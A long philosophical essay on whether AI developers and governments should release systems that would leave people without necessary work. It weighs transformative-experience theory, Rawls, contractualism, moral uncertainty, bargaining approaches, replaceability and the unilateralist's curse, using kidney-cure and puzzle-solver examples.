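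Moving in steps doesn't by itself keep the option to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites earlier research on when a series of decisions contains a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what can go wrong in the meantime, and a decision that is still worth making by then.

Access over the internet meets these conditions better than publishing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it, because a company can end online access but cannot recall copies of the weights. The time between steps also matters. If a new model arrives every few months and a loss of purpose takes years to show, each release will go ahead before anyone knows the effects of the last one.

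Adopting a technology in steps uses up the option to turn back when people stop maintaining the alternative. Suppose hospitals hand over another tenth of their slides to machines every year for ten years. By the third year, hardly any students choose pathology because they can see that machines will take over the work. The profession has already begun to die out, even though pathologists still read 70% of the slides and ministers may believe they have seven more opportunities to stop.

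Users also come to depend on the systems they have. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils. Developers also commit money in advance. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. A company that has already paid for the next step in development has a strong incentive to take it.

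### When the choice changes the people who judge it

In its decision, the government assumed that everyone would recognise success. But people might adapt by no longer caring whether they are needed. People in 2080 might rate their world at +10, while people today would rate it at −12 if they could see it in full detail. Waiting would not show who was right, since the two groups could agree on every fact and still rate the world differently.

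The philosophers L. A. Paul and Edna Ullmann-Margalit have studied choices of this kind in individual lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful and that you cannot understand it until you do it. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) defines an experience as transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it and it also changes what you care about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. You cannot know beforehand what it will be like to love that child, and afterwards you will judge your life by different priorities.

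Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends with children had. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. He now approved of the kind of person his old self had not wanted to become. She asks who can judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

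A society that gave up necessary work could be in the same position. People today might dread becoming a society of hobbyists, and the hobbyists might pity people who had to be useful to feel worthwhile. Both groups' preferences may have adapted to their circumstances, and neither judgment is neutral on Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's view.

People's later approval of a decision is weak evidence that it was right. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country. If people's values would adapt to either world, most would probably come to approve of whichever one they lived in.

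Some philosophers think people can know more about transformative experiences than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports suggestions that caring for a much younger sibling, or even raising a cat, teaches something about parenthood. Long holidays, unemployment and retirement may similarly give some idea of life without a job. But better predictions would not solve the whole problem. The man who feared becoming boring correctly predicted the change in himself, but he still had to decide whether to judge it by his old values or his new ones.

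Richard Pettigrew's solution, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to take a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. If people today rate the new world at −12 and people in 2080 rate it at +10, the government should go ahead if it gives today's values less than about 45% of the weight. Paul objects that this treats your future self as somebody else. The objection has less force for a society, since most people in 2080 will be different people from those alive today. Choosing the weights is difficult. If everyone counted equally, later generations would outnumber people alive today, and their values could justify almost any change they would grow up to like.

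### Ways of choosing anyway

One proposal is to rely on the judgment of people who have already had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mystery box that everyone has enjoyed looking into, although nobody can say what it was like. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that relying on other people's ratings is not an authentic way to make a choice about your own life. This objection matters less to a government, which often has to rely on other people's reports.

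It is hard to find the right people to ask. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, notes that even if half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, you cannot conclude that your own chance is 50% unless you know you don't belong to a group with different odds. If you plan to decline pain relief, for example, perhaps only a tenth of the mothers who did so felt that way. For the same reason, contented retirees are a poor guide for a twenty-year-old.

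If one country gave up necessary work before the rest, its citizens could give better evidence about life without it, but their values might have changed as the vampires' had. Other countries could look instead at things that people with either set of values care about, such as physical health and lasting friendships. They could also watch which way people moved if they were free to live in either kind of country. Movement in both directions would be informative, because people who returned would have tried both lives.

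Paul proposes choosing based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. A person might reasonably have a child or emigrate on this basis. It is a worse reason for changing everyone's life, because it would force the discovery on people who do not want it. Curiosity also gives little reason to hurry, because a society that waits can still find out later what life without necessary work is like, whereas one that goes ahead may be unable to return.

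Agnes Callard, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, objects that a wish to discover does not help you choose between two discoveries. She describes a more gradual process, in which someone who wants to appreciate wine begins with only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate and comes to understand it by practising. While others still needed them, people could prepare in this way for a life without necessary work, by taking music, friendship or sport more seriously. If they found that these could give them more of what they now get from work, they would have some reason of their own to move further towards such a life.

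According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit thought that big decisions might be reasonable even if they could not be fully rational, and that people should make them smaller by reducing both the break with their old life and the difficulty of going back. A couple unsure about marriage might live together first. Similarly, a region could let machines take over nearly all its work for five years, with everyone's income guaranteed, while keeping its training schemes open and its residents' jobs available.

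Even a trial on this scale would involve a trade-off over how long it lasted. Residents might treat a one-year trial as a long holiday and keep the values they started with. They would learn far more about living without necessary work if the trial lasted thirty years, but by then many would have changed their values, and those who had grown up during it would never have held the old ones. The organisers could partly deal with this by asking residents at the start what would count as failure and asking again at the end. A result that did not count as failure under either set of answers would be a good reason to continue.

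If the answers conflicted, the region would have some reason to preserve its old skills a little longer. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) argues that uncertainty about what people will want in future can be a powerful reason for conserving things. Teaching a few hundred people to read slides would cost little and would leave the choice open to a later generation that might want it. The same reasoning would not justify withholding cures from patients during the thirty-year trial, and the region's hospitals could from the first day share whatever its machines discovered.

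## Claims that may not be outweighed, and choosing between moral theories

In the Treasury's calculations and Bostrom's, a large enough gain to some people outweighs any loss to others. But many philosophers think certain claims hold no matter how many people would gain from setting them aside. A person's claim to self-respect, or to a part in useful work, might be one of these.

Two hypothetical AI systems help to compare these views. The first would cure a kidney disease that kills 1,000 people a year, leaving 2,000 kidney specialists with nothing to do. The second would take an afternoon to solve a famous set of unsolved number puzzles to which 1,000 people have devoted their lives. Ten million more people follow their progress, but nothing practical depends on the answers. In both cases, everyone who loses a role keeps their income.

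Adding up gains and losses supports releasing both. If each puzzle solver lost 0.6 points of life satisfaction, their combined loss would be £7.8 million a year at the Treasury's price. If each follower would pay £1 a year to read the machine's solutions, the gain would be £10 million a year.

### Self-respect

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would want "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunity and income, which are useful whatever a person's aims. He considered the social basis of self-respect perhaps the most important of these. Rawls defined self-respect as the conviction that your aims are worth pursuing and confidence that you can pursue them. He thought people would want to avoid "at almost any cost" conditions that undermine it.

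Someone who might turn out to be either a patient or a specialist would surely choose to release the cure. Rawls wrote little about such cases because he assumed, for simplicity, that everyone was healthy enough to take part in society. The puzzle case is harder to decide because the answer depends on whether self-respect requires being needed. In 1971, Rawls thought that belonging to a group whose members valued what you did was normally enough for self-respect, and a puzzle club could be such a group.

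Rawls later put more emphasis on work. In a 1996 passage reproduced in For Work / Against Work, an online collection of writings about work, he wanted society to act as employer of last resort. He wrote that without long-term security and the chance of meaningful work, citizens lose their self-respect and the sense that they are "members of society and not simply caught in it". Udell (2016) would add employment to the list of primary goods. Employment may already count as a basis of self-respect, but Udell sees that connection as a reason to add it, since goods are on the list because they matter for self-respect. *Meaningful Work, Worthwhile Life, and Self-Respect* argues instead that Rawls never assumed self-respect came from wage labour alone, and that his theory could accommodate a basic income even though he opposed one.

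Rawls thought that people who "surf all day off Malibu" should find a way to support themselves and had no claim to public funds. He was objecting to living off other people's work, and that objection would no longer apply if machines did the work. His remarks are therefore more useful to a person who becomes unnecessary while others still have jobs than to a whole society in which nobody has one. An employer of last resort could also give the puzzle solvers a salary and an office, but that would not make anyone need their solutions.

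### A claim to contribute

Other philosophers treat being useful as a matter of justice in its own right. Sayer explains Paul Gomberg's idea of "contributive justice", which concerns what people can contribute through work as well as what they receive. Complex, interesting work develops people's abilities and earns them recognition. As long as most of this work is concentrated in a minority of jobs, many workers have little chance to gain these benefits. Gomberg would share the interesting tasks among all jobs.

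Michael Sandel uses the same term in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2024), he writes that people left behind by globalisation feared "growing obsolescence", because society no longer seemed to need their skills. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* reports his view that people want to contribute through their work, not only make a living from it.

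On this view, the kidney specialists have a claim to some useful role, but not to that particular one while others are open to them. The patients have the same claim, and they cannot contribute anything if they die, so the cure should go ahead. Oddly, the puzzle solvers have a weaker claim than the specialists, because less depended on their work. Contributive justice is generally hard to use as a reason to hold back machines, because it gives the most protection to useful work, and others would suffer most if that work were kept in human hands.

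It may be a better guide to sharing out whatever work remains. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, list five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaningfulness and social contribution. They argue that people could in principle find the first four elsewhere, but not contribution, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. Making ice cream and caring for a relative count as work, but going for a jog does not. They suggest that contribution might no longer matter to justice once machines did most of the work. One possible reason is that people owe each other a contribution only because somebody has to do the work. But that reason would remove only the duty to contribute, and many people would still want to contribute.

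Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect care that depends on human feeling to resist automation, and they want everyone to share its burdens equally. For someone who agreed with Sandel, sharing this care equally would also share out one of the last reliable chances to be needed. Celentano argues in *Labor automation for fair cooperation* that machines should provide meaningful work for all. Fairness then applies to how developers design a system as well as to whether they release it. For example, the makers of the kidney cure might leave follow-up care to people.

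### A minimum that everyone should reach

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) and earlier books, Martha Nussbaum lists ten things that everyone should be able to do or have, at least up to a minimum level. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, using one's imagination, planning one's own life, having relationships and playing. In her theory, a society that leaves anyone below the minimum for any of the ten treats that person unjustly, and it cannot make up for the shortfall by giving them more of something else. For example, a generous income would not excuse leaving people isolated or humiliated.

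The cure should go ahead because the kidney patients are below the threshold for life and health. The specialists have lost something they valued, but they can still plan their lives, see their friends and learn something new. In the puzzle case, probably nobody is below a threshold whatever the laboratory does. Nussbaum's theory therefore leaves the decision open, but it requires society to support any solver whom the loss would push into isolation or despair.

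Thresholds would matter more if AI took over nearly all work. Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, but people could have that right even if there were no jobs to find. She also includes working in relationships of mutual recognition with other workers, which could disappear. Nussbaum regards her list as open to revision, so one could propose adding the ability to be of use to somebody. A critic might answer that the items already on the list, including play and friendship, are enough for a good life.

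### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares individuals' claims instead of adding them up. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle permitting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people may object only on their own behalf, so a hundred small objections never add up to a large one. Rejecting a principle is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily.

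A kidney patient who will die without the cure has a stronger complaint against withholding it than a specialist has against releasing it. The specialist will lose her life's work, which is bad but not as bad as dying. This would be true even if there were two million specialists. Comparing individual complaints gives the objection to withholding a cure a firmer basis than counting lives does, because the objection would hold even if the cure saved only one person.

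Scanlon's Rescue Principle leads to the same conclusion. Under this principle, it is wrong to let something very bad happen to someone if you could prevent it with a slight or moderate sacrifice. A specialist might object that losing her vocation is more than a moderate sacrifice, but Elizabeth Ashford has argued that contractualist reasoning also requires great sacrifices, provided they are significantly smaller than the harm they prevent.

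In the puzzle machine case, by contrast, a follower who has to do without the solutions loses enjoyment worth about £1 a year, while a solver might never rebuild her life if the machine is released. Under contractualism, the ten million followers cannot combine their complaints, so the theory seems to support restraint even though adding up the gains and losses favoured release.

The followers have a better reply than this suggests, because Scanlon's test applies to general principles. Complaints from different people cannot be added together, but one person can count everything she would lose under a principle. If a principle let anyone block a system that threatened their vocation, each follower would lose the benefits of every blocked system. At the Treasury's price, a solver's 0.6 points are worth £7,800 a year. A follower would lose as much if the principle blocked 7,800 systems that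 were each worth £1 a year to her. She could reasonably reject a principle that protected every vocation, though perhaps not one that protected a few.

People can also complain about how a principle treats them. A person can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race even if a random draw would have given her the same burden. A puzzle solver could likewise object if a company took her half-finished solution, completed it by machine and published it as its own, much as outsiders did to the game decompilers. She would be objecting to the manner of release, which the company could change without withholding anything.

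### The objection that numbers matter

Suppose releasing an AI system would save one patient's life but leave eight billion people without a useful role. If we compare people's complaints one by one and never add them together, the patient has the strongest complaint, so the system should be released. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so a contractualist might have to toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, leaving four claims unopposed, and that ignoring these would mean acting as if those four people were not there. But this reply only breaks ties,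 so it cannot help the eight billion unless losing a useful role is as bad as death.

Derek Parfit pressed the objection with a case of unequal losses. Suppose Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. You can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, Blue included, live to 35. Blue's interest in gaining 40 years is stronger than anyone else's in gaining five, but Parfit thought it clearly false that Blue should get the 40 years. He suggested letting people combine their complaints while giving stronger claims to those who are worse off, which is close to the prioritarian view.

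On Parfit's revised view, the cure would still go ahead. The decision about the puzzles would become close, because the followers could now pool their £10 million. The solvers' £7.8 million loss would need about 30% extra weight to match it, which is a lot for people who would, on average, be only slightly less satisfied than everyone else.

Another reply, the "Relevance View", is that smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in importance. Scanlon imagined a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Nobody can free the technician without interrupting the broadcast, and Scanlon thought no number of viewers could justify leaving him there. On the Relevance View, a follower's curiosity is similarly irrelevant to a solver's vocation, and a vocation is probably irrelevant to a life. But a million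 lost vocations might together outweigh one patient's few months of illness. This seems the most plausible position for the two cases.

The Relevance View is hard to apply widely. Van Gils (2019) argues that any version of it works only when no more than two groups have competing claims, but the release of a medical system affects patients, specialists, trainees and taxpayers. Van Gils proposes an alternative that can handle any number of groups but cannot justify Scanlon's conclusion about the World Cup, and thinks contractualists should accept that limitation.

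In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that two of his contributions "may well have been mistakes". One was building a specific moral theory on the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to each other.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

An official who has to decide about the puzzle machine cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Suppose she has 0.7 credence in a view that adds up everyone's gains and losses, meaning that she thinks it 70% likely to be right. She has 0.3 credence in a view that gives special protection to people's vocations. Compared with withholding the machine, releasing it scores +10 on the totals view and −20 on the vocation view. One proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging the scores according to how likely each view is to be right:

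0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

She should therefore release the machine. If her credence in the vocation view rose above one third, she should withhold it; at 0.4, for example, the result would be −2.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. With 0.7 credence in the totals view, the official would release the machine even if release scored −2,000 on the other view. Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty think this rule gives too little weight to what is at stake under less likely theories.

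MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the averaging rule by comparing moral doubts with factual ones. They imagine Sophie, who is sure it would be wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken. The official may likewise not know whether she doubts that the puzzle solvers would recover, which is a question of fact, or that it matters whether anyone needs them.

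The source of the numbers is a serious problem for the rule. Each theory can provide a scale for comparing options, but neither necessarily determines how many points on one scale equal a point on the other. Release would be worth +4 if the official halved the vocation view's score to −10, but −5 if she doubled it to −40.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how hard it can be to find an exchange rate even between similar theories. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts each year equally, but a prioritarian might measure the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the prioritarian scale (√25 − √16). For a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and about 0.54 (√73 − √64). One prioritarian point is therefore worth 9 utilitarian points if you match the scales using the younger patient, and about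 17 if you use the older one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several attempts to solve the problem. One uses what the theories agree about. If one view values only welfare and another values welfare plus being needed, the official can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both. This would work well for Lederman's view of service, but not for a theory with entirely different foundations. Ted Lockhart proposed giving each theory's best available option the same score, and each theory's worst option the same score. But with only two options, this amounts to following the more likely theory, so the size of the puzzle solvers' loss would again make no difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise how widely each theory's scores vary, but the result depends on which options one includes.

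Some theories do not provide numbers. A follower of Rawls who thinks self-respect cannot be traded for other goods would refuse to score its loss at −20, or at any other number that enough convenience could outweigh. Other theories give numbers so large that they can determine the decision even when the official has little credence in them, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For instance, Lederman's hardline pessimists might score release at −2,000. If the official had only 1% credence in their view, the expected value would still fall to about −10.

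### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. He offered this as a metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it into a procedure. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options, believing that a lottery will choose the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates are imaginary, so no real person is deceived, and their belief in the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

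Suppose 70 delegates care about total welfare and 30 are hardline pessimists who oppose releasing even the cure. Each group rates the possible policies on its own scale from 0 to 100, with ratings invented for this example.

| Policy | 70 welfare delegates | 30 pessimist delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 |
| Release medical systems, but reserve some fields for people | 95 | 60 |
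| Withhold everything | 0 | 100 |
| No deal, leaving a 70% chance of full release and a 30% chance of none | 70 | 30 |

The reserved fields might include puzzles, music and local history. The welfare delegates would give up little by reserving them, because nobody urgently needs the results. The pessimists would gain much more, because many people could find a role in those fields. Both groups do better than they would without a deal, so they agree to release the medical systems and reserve the other fields. With these ratings, the compromise would suit both groups for any credence in the welfare view between 40% and 95%.

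This result does not depend on comparing the two scales. If the pessimists multiplied all their ratings by ten, they would still prefer the same deals. But under the averaging rule, withholding everything would then score 300, the compromise 246.5 and full release 70, so the official would have to withhold the cure. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, regard not having to compare scales as a major advantage of bargaining.

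They prefer to imagine a marketplace in which each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources. A foundation with £100 million might then spend £70 million on medical AI and £30 million on keeping people in skilled work. If one representative would pay to automate teaching and the other to protect teachers from automation, their spending would cancel out, and both might do better by agreeing to spend the money on mosquito nets.

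The compromise can disappear if the delegates consider one decision at a time. On the puzzle machine alone, the pessimists have nothing to trade, so they lose by 70 votes to 30. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider this a serious fault because the choice of which decisions to group together seems arbitrary and nobody can plan a whole life at once. Newberry and Ord admit that separate votes can also produce cycles, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

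Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the delegates should consider all the plans a person can decide on at that moment. The reply works fairly well for a legislature, which could release medical systems and reserve other fields in a single law. A laboratory that reviews each product as it is finished would be more likely to release them all, even if its staff gave the same weight to the pessimists' view.

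### Whether a reserve would be real

The deal also depends on whether a reserve would give people what the pessimists want for them. A laboratory could run its machine on every puzzle and lock the answers away. The solvers would then repeat work the machine had already done, and a single leak would end the arrangement. If the laboratory never ran the machine on the puzzles, the solvers could still be the first to discover the answers, and followers would have to wait until they did.

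Even so, like the people in Restrepo's zone without AGI, the followers would depend on the solvers only because of an agreement. If the solvers all stopped, the government could lift the reserve and have the answers the same day. So a reserve can protect discovery, achievement and a community of practice, but people would be needed only in a much weaker sense.

That does not make it a pretence, as long as everybody knows how it works. Rawls thought that people should still be able to accept the principles of a just society when they know the reasons for them. Chess passes this test, since players know that engines are better and still enjoy the game. A government that told people their work was essential when it was not would fail it.

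A reserve must also withstand the kind of hidden AI use that troubled the decompilers. Fields in which people perform in front of an audience, such as piano, should therefore be easier to reserve than fields in which others see only the finished product, such as puzzle solving, where a machine could have written the answer.

The welfare lost by reserving a field can also change. Number theory once seemed to have no practical use, and it now helps to protect online payments. If the puzzles turned out to matter for designing drugs, reserving them might lower the welfare delegates' rating of the compromise by 40 points instead of 5, leaving it at 60, below the 70 they could expect without a deal. A sensible reserve would therefore end as soon as anyone's health or safety depended on the results. But a field would then stay reserved only while its results did not matter much. If the pessimists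 decided that such a reserve was worth only 25 to them, they would reject the deal and take their 30% chance of withholding everything.

Some work needs no such protection because the people who receive it want a human being. A dying patient who asks for someone to sit with her really does need a person. This kind of work could last as long as people want each other's company, and it could employ some of the specialists whom the kidney cure replaced. It would help less for a puzzle solver who chose to work with numbers because she preferred them to company.

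## Whether one developer or a whole society should decide

Reserving puzzles for human solvers works only as long as every AI developer leaves those puzzles alone. If one developer does so and another solves them later, the human solvers still lose their role. The same problem arises whenever a developer considers withholding a system to avoid making people obsolete, because several companies could usually build it.

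### If a rival would build it anyway

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". This is a replaceability argument, in which the value of a choice is the difference it makes. A laboratory that abstains therefore gets credit only for preventing the losses that would have occurred before a rival caught up.

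Suppose a version of the translation program saves its ten million customers £15 each a year, or £150 million in total, while the 50,000 translators lose £195 million a year. People are then £45 million a year worse off overall. If only one laboratory could build the program, that laboratory should not build it. But if a rival would release the same program three months later, holding back would give the translators three more months in their roles, worth £48.75 million, while customers would miss out on £37.5 million in savings. The result would be a one-time net gain of £11.25 million.

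The laboratory might do more good by going first. If it could persuade customers to keep translators on as editors, and this reduced the translators' loss by a tenth, the arrangement would need to last only about seven months to do more good than restraint. Amodei similarly thinks AI companies may have "some room" to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff rather than the same with fewer, but he expects the market to produce both eventually. Customers who wanted the cheapest translation could go to the rival.

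The three-month delay is also a guess. If there were a 10% chance that nobody else would build the program for five years, the average delay would be almost nine months, and the gain from restraint would rise to about £33 million. So a laboratory that considers only the most likely date could badly underestimate the gain from restraint. But a laboratory that is already behind its rivals would not delay the program by dropping out.

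A developer that dismisses the harm from a release because a rival would have caused it anyway cannot take credit for benefits the rival would also have delivered. If a rival would release the pathology system three months later, the first laboratory's release gives patients 250 extra years of life in total, however long hospitals use it.

The belief that someone else will release a system anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer that nobody released the translation program, but neither wants to lose customers to the other. Each expects the other to release it, so both do. According to the magazine Salmagundi, many factory owners in the early nineteenth century wanted to honour an old moral compact with their workers on wages and employment. Those who refused to buy the new machines lost the market to competitors who bought them. The owners' goodwill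 was apparently real, but it could not protect the weavers unless the same rule bound every owner.

AI companies are under similar pressure. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that developers racing to build superintelligence may spend less on safety research and become less willing to accept delays. A developer that joins the race because others have adds to the pressure on them and leaves itself less time for any help it had hoped to give the people it displaces.

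The laboratories could agree among themselves to hold back, but doing so to protect translators might well break competition law, because the agreement would look like a cartel to customers. A legislature could openly impose the same limit on every company at once. It could also keep a foreign pathology system out of the country's hospitals, but it could not stop someone abroad from publishing the answers to a set of puzzles.

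One company's restraint may also change what the others do. In January, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. It is hard to know whether the first announcement prompted the others or all four were reacting to the same events. Keeping to a slower pace is also much harder than endorsing one, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes disagreement over a coordinated slowdown within days of the announcements.

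Even so, rivals' behavior is evidently less fixed than the replaceability argument assumes. But the companies called for a slowdown for safety reasons. Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. A company willing to slow down to prevent that might not do so to keep translators from becoming obsolete.

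Some philosophers object to judging acts only by the difference they make. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and make faster progress. Williams thought it matters that George himself would be doing the work, which a simple comparison of outcomes leaves out.

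An engineer who refuses to work on the pathology system could say the same, and her employer should respect it. But her case is weaker than George's. The pathologists have no right to be protected from a better competitor, so releasing the system is not wrong in the way that making nerve gas is. Asking how much of the loss a refusal would prevent makes sense if the loss is only one consideration to weigh against others, but it makes less sense where the conduct is wrong in itself. For example, a company that took a puzzle solver's half-finished solution and published it as its own could not excuse itself by pointing out that a rival would soon have stolen it.

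### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

Suppose five laboratories could each release a system that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If only one laboratory had the system, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. With five it is 41%, because a single mistake is enough, and with ten it is 65%.

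*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts more often than it should. This can happen even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, known as the winner's curse. The winning bidder valued the item most highly, and so is quite likely to have paid too much. In the same way, the laboratory that releases a system first is likely to be the one that most overestimated its benefits.

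Bostrom and his two co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. One way to follow it is to treat others' restraint as evidence against acting. Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to release a system that is as likely to be good as bad, and each has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. If four decide against release and one is in favour, the odds that the system is good are 1 to 729, so the fifth laboratory should conclude that it has almost certainly made a mistake. But this assumes that the laboratories judged independently. If three of the four simply copied the other one, there are only two independent opinions, one on each side, and the odds are even.

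*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act, contrary to the common idea that the curse is a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. That is true, but a laboratory would have to know roughly how many others had considered and rejected the same system, and companies seldom announce products they have decided not to make.

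A different objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Many useful inventions spread because the inventor did not need anyone's permission. The principle may still be right for choices that are unusually hard to undo, and history has few examples of those on the scale of superintelligence.

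Laboratories may also disagree about obsolescence for reasons that no evidence could settle. Suppose five laboratories accept the same forecast of how people would live without necessary work. Four think that never being needed would be a terrible loss, and the fifth thinks that games and friendship would be enough. The others' restraint doesn't show that the fifth has made a factual mistake, but if the fifth releases advanced AI, it decides for everybody. Competition makes this worse, because the laboratory least troubled by obsolescence has the least reason to hesitate and may well release first.

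Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken laboratory could block a system that would do more good than harm. If each of five laboratories judged independently and had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing such a system, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them blocked it. A hospital would face the same problem if it needed the agreement of every profession that a new machine affected. A majority vote among the five laboratories avoids both problems, because at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

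### Whether a developer has the standing to choose

Nobody elected the laboratory to decide whether pathology should end as a profession or be preserved at patients' expense. Amodei himself ranks AI companies among the serious dangers of powerful AI, and says they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that people should not accept corporations dictating unilaterally how society uses AI. By the same reasoning, people should hesitate to let corporations decide unilaterally to withhold AI from society.

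Buyers acting freely can end a profession without anyone having decided that it should end. A developer might argue that releasing a system dictates nothing, because each hospital remains free to buy it or not. This is a fair argument for a single hospital choosing a second reader for its pathology slides. It is less convincing once a few hospitals have replaced their pathologists and cut their costs, since the rest may have to follow to balance their budgets. Students choosing a speciality would notice well before then.

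How much a developer imposes on people also depends on whether others could build the system. If rivals could, one laboratory can largely settle the question for everyone by releasing the system, but not by refusing to. A developer that is unsure of its authority then has some reason to hold back until a legislature has considered the question. The position is reversed if the laboratory is the only one with a cure for the kidney disease. Its refusal would settle the question for patients who will die this year, and they could fairly challenge its right to do that.

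Most releases have much lower stakes. A company is entitled not to make a crossword-writing program, just as a publisher is entitled to turn down a book. It needs no special standing to decline, because it isn't preventing anyone else from making one.

### What developers have written about purpose

Amodei lists the loss of purpose among the risks of powerful AI. He writes that finding purpose in such a world is "a matter of attitude". He argues that purpose does not depend on being the best in the world at something, and that people can find it over very long periods in stories and projects they love. He thinks society has to break the link between producing economic value and self-worth, and accepts that it might handle this badly.

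This answer works better for someone like Lee Sedol, who could no longer be the best, than for a doctor who can no longer save anyone. The doctor may never have cared about being the best. Projects she loves would give her achievement and perhaps company, but not the service that Lederman thinks makes a life go better.

Amodei also describes a darker possibility, in which an AI watches people constantly and tells them exactly what to do and say. They might live "good" lives without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". He takes this as a reason to improve the document that sets out how Claude should behave, so that AI models serve their users' long-term interests. This decision about the form of a system could matter. For example, a model might encourage a student to work out a proof instead of handing it to her, although that would not make anyone need her proof.

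Most of Amodei's proposals for the labour market concern income or information. He wants better data on which jobs AI is taking over, more philanthropy, and higher taxes on the enormous wealth he expects. He also suggests that companies find new roles for staff, and that they might eventually keep paying people "long after they are no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense". Those employees would be in the same position as the pathologists on full pay. He regards all these measures as ways to gain time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

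In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that always serve people, stay within limits and are aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. The limits are meant to keep humans in control, but they would do little to protect pathologists, whose job is medical diagnosis.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, the company's goal, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Achieving that goal would cause much of the loss at issue, or at least make it possible. In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to the goal first. A developer can therefore commit in writing to limit what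 it does in a race, though OpenAI made this commitment for the sake of safety rather than to prevent human obsolescence.

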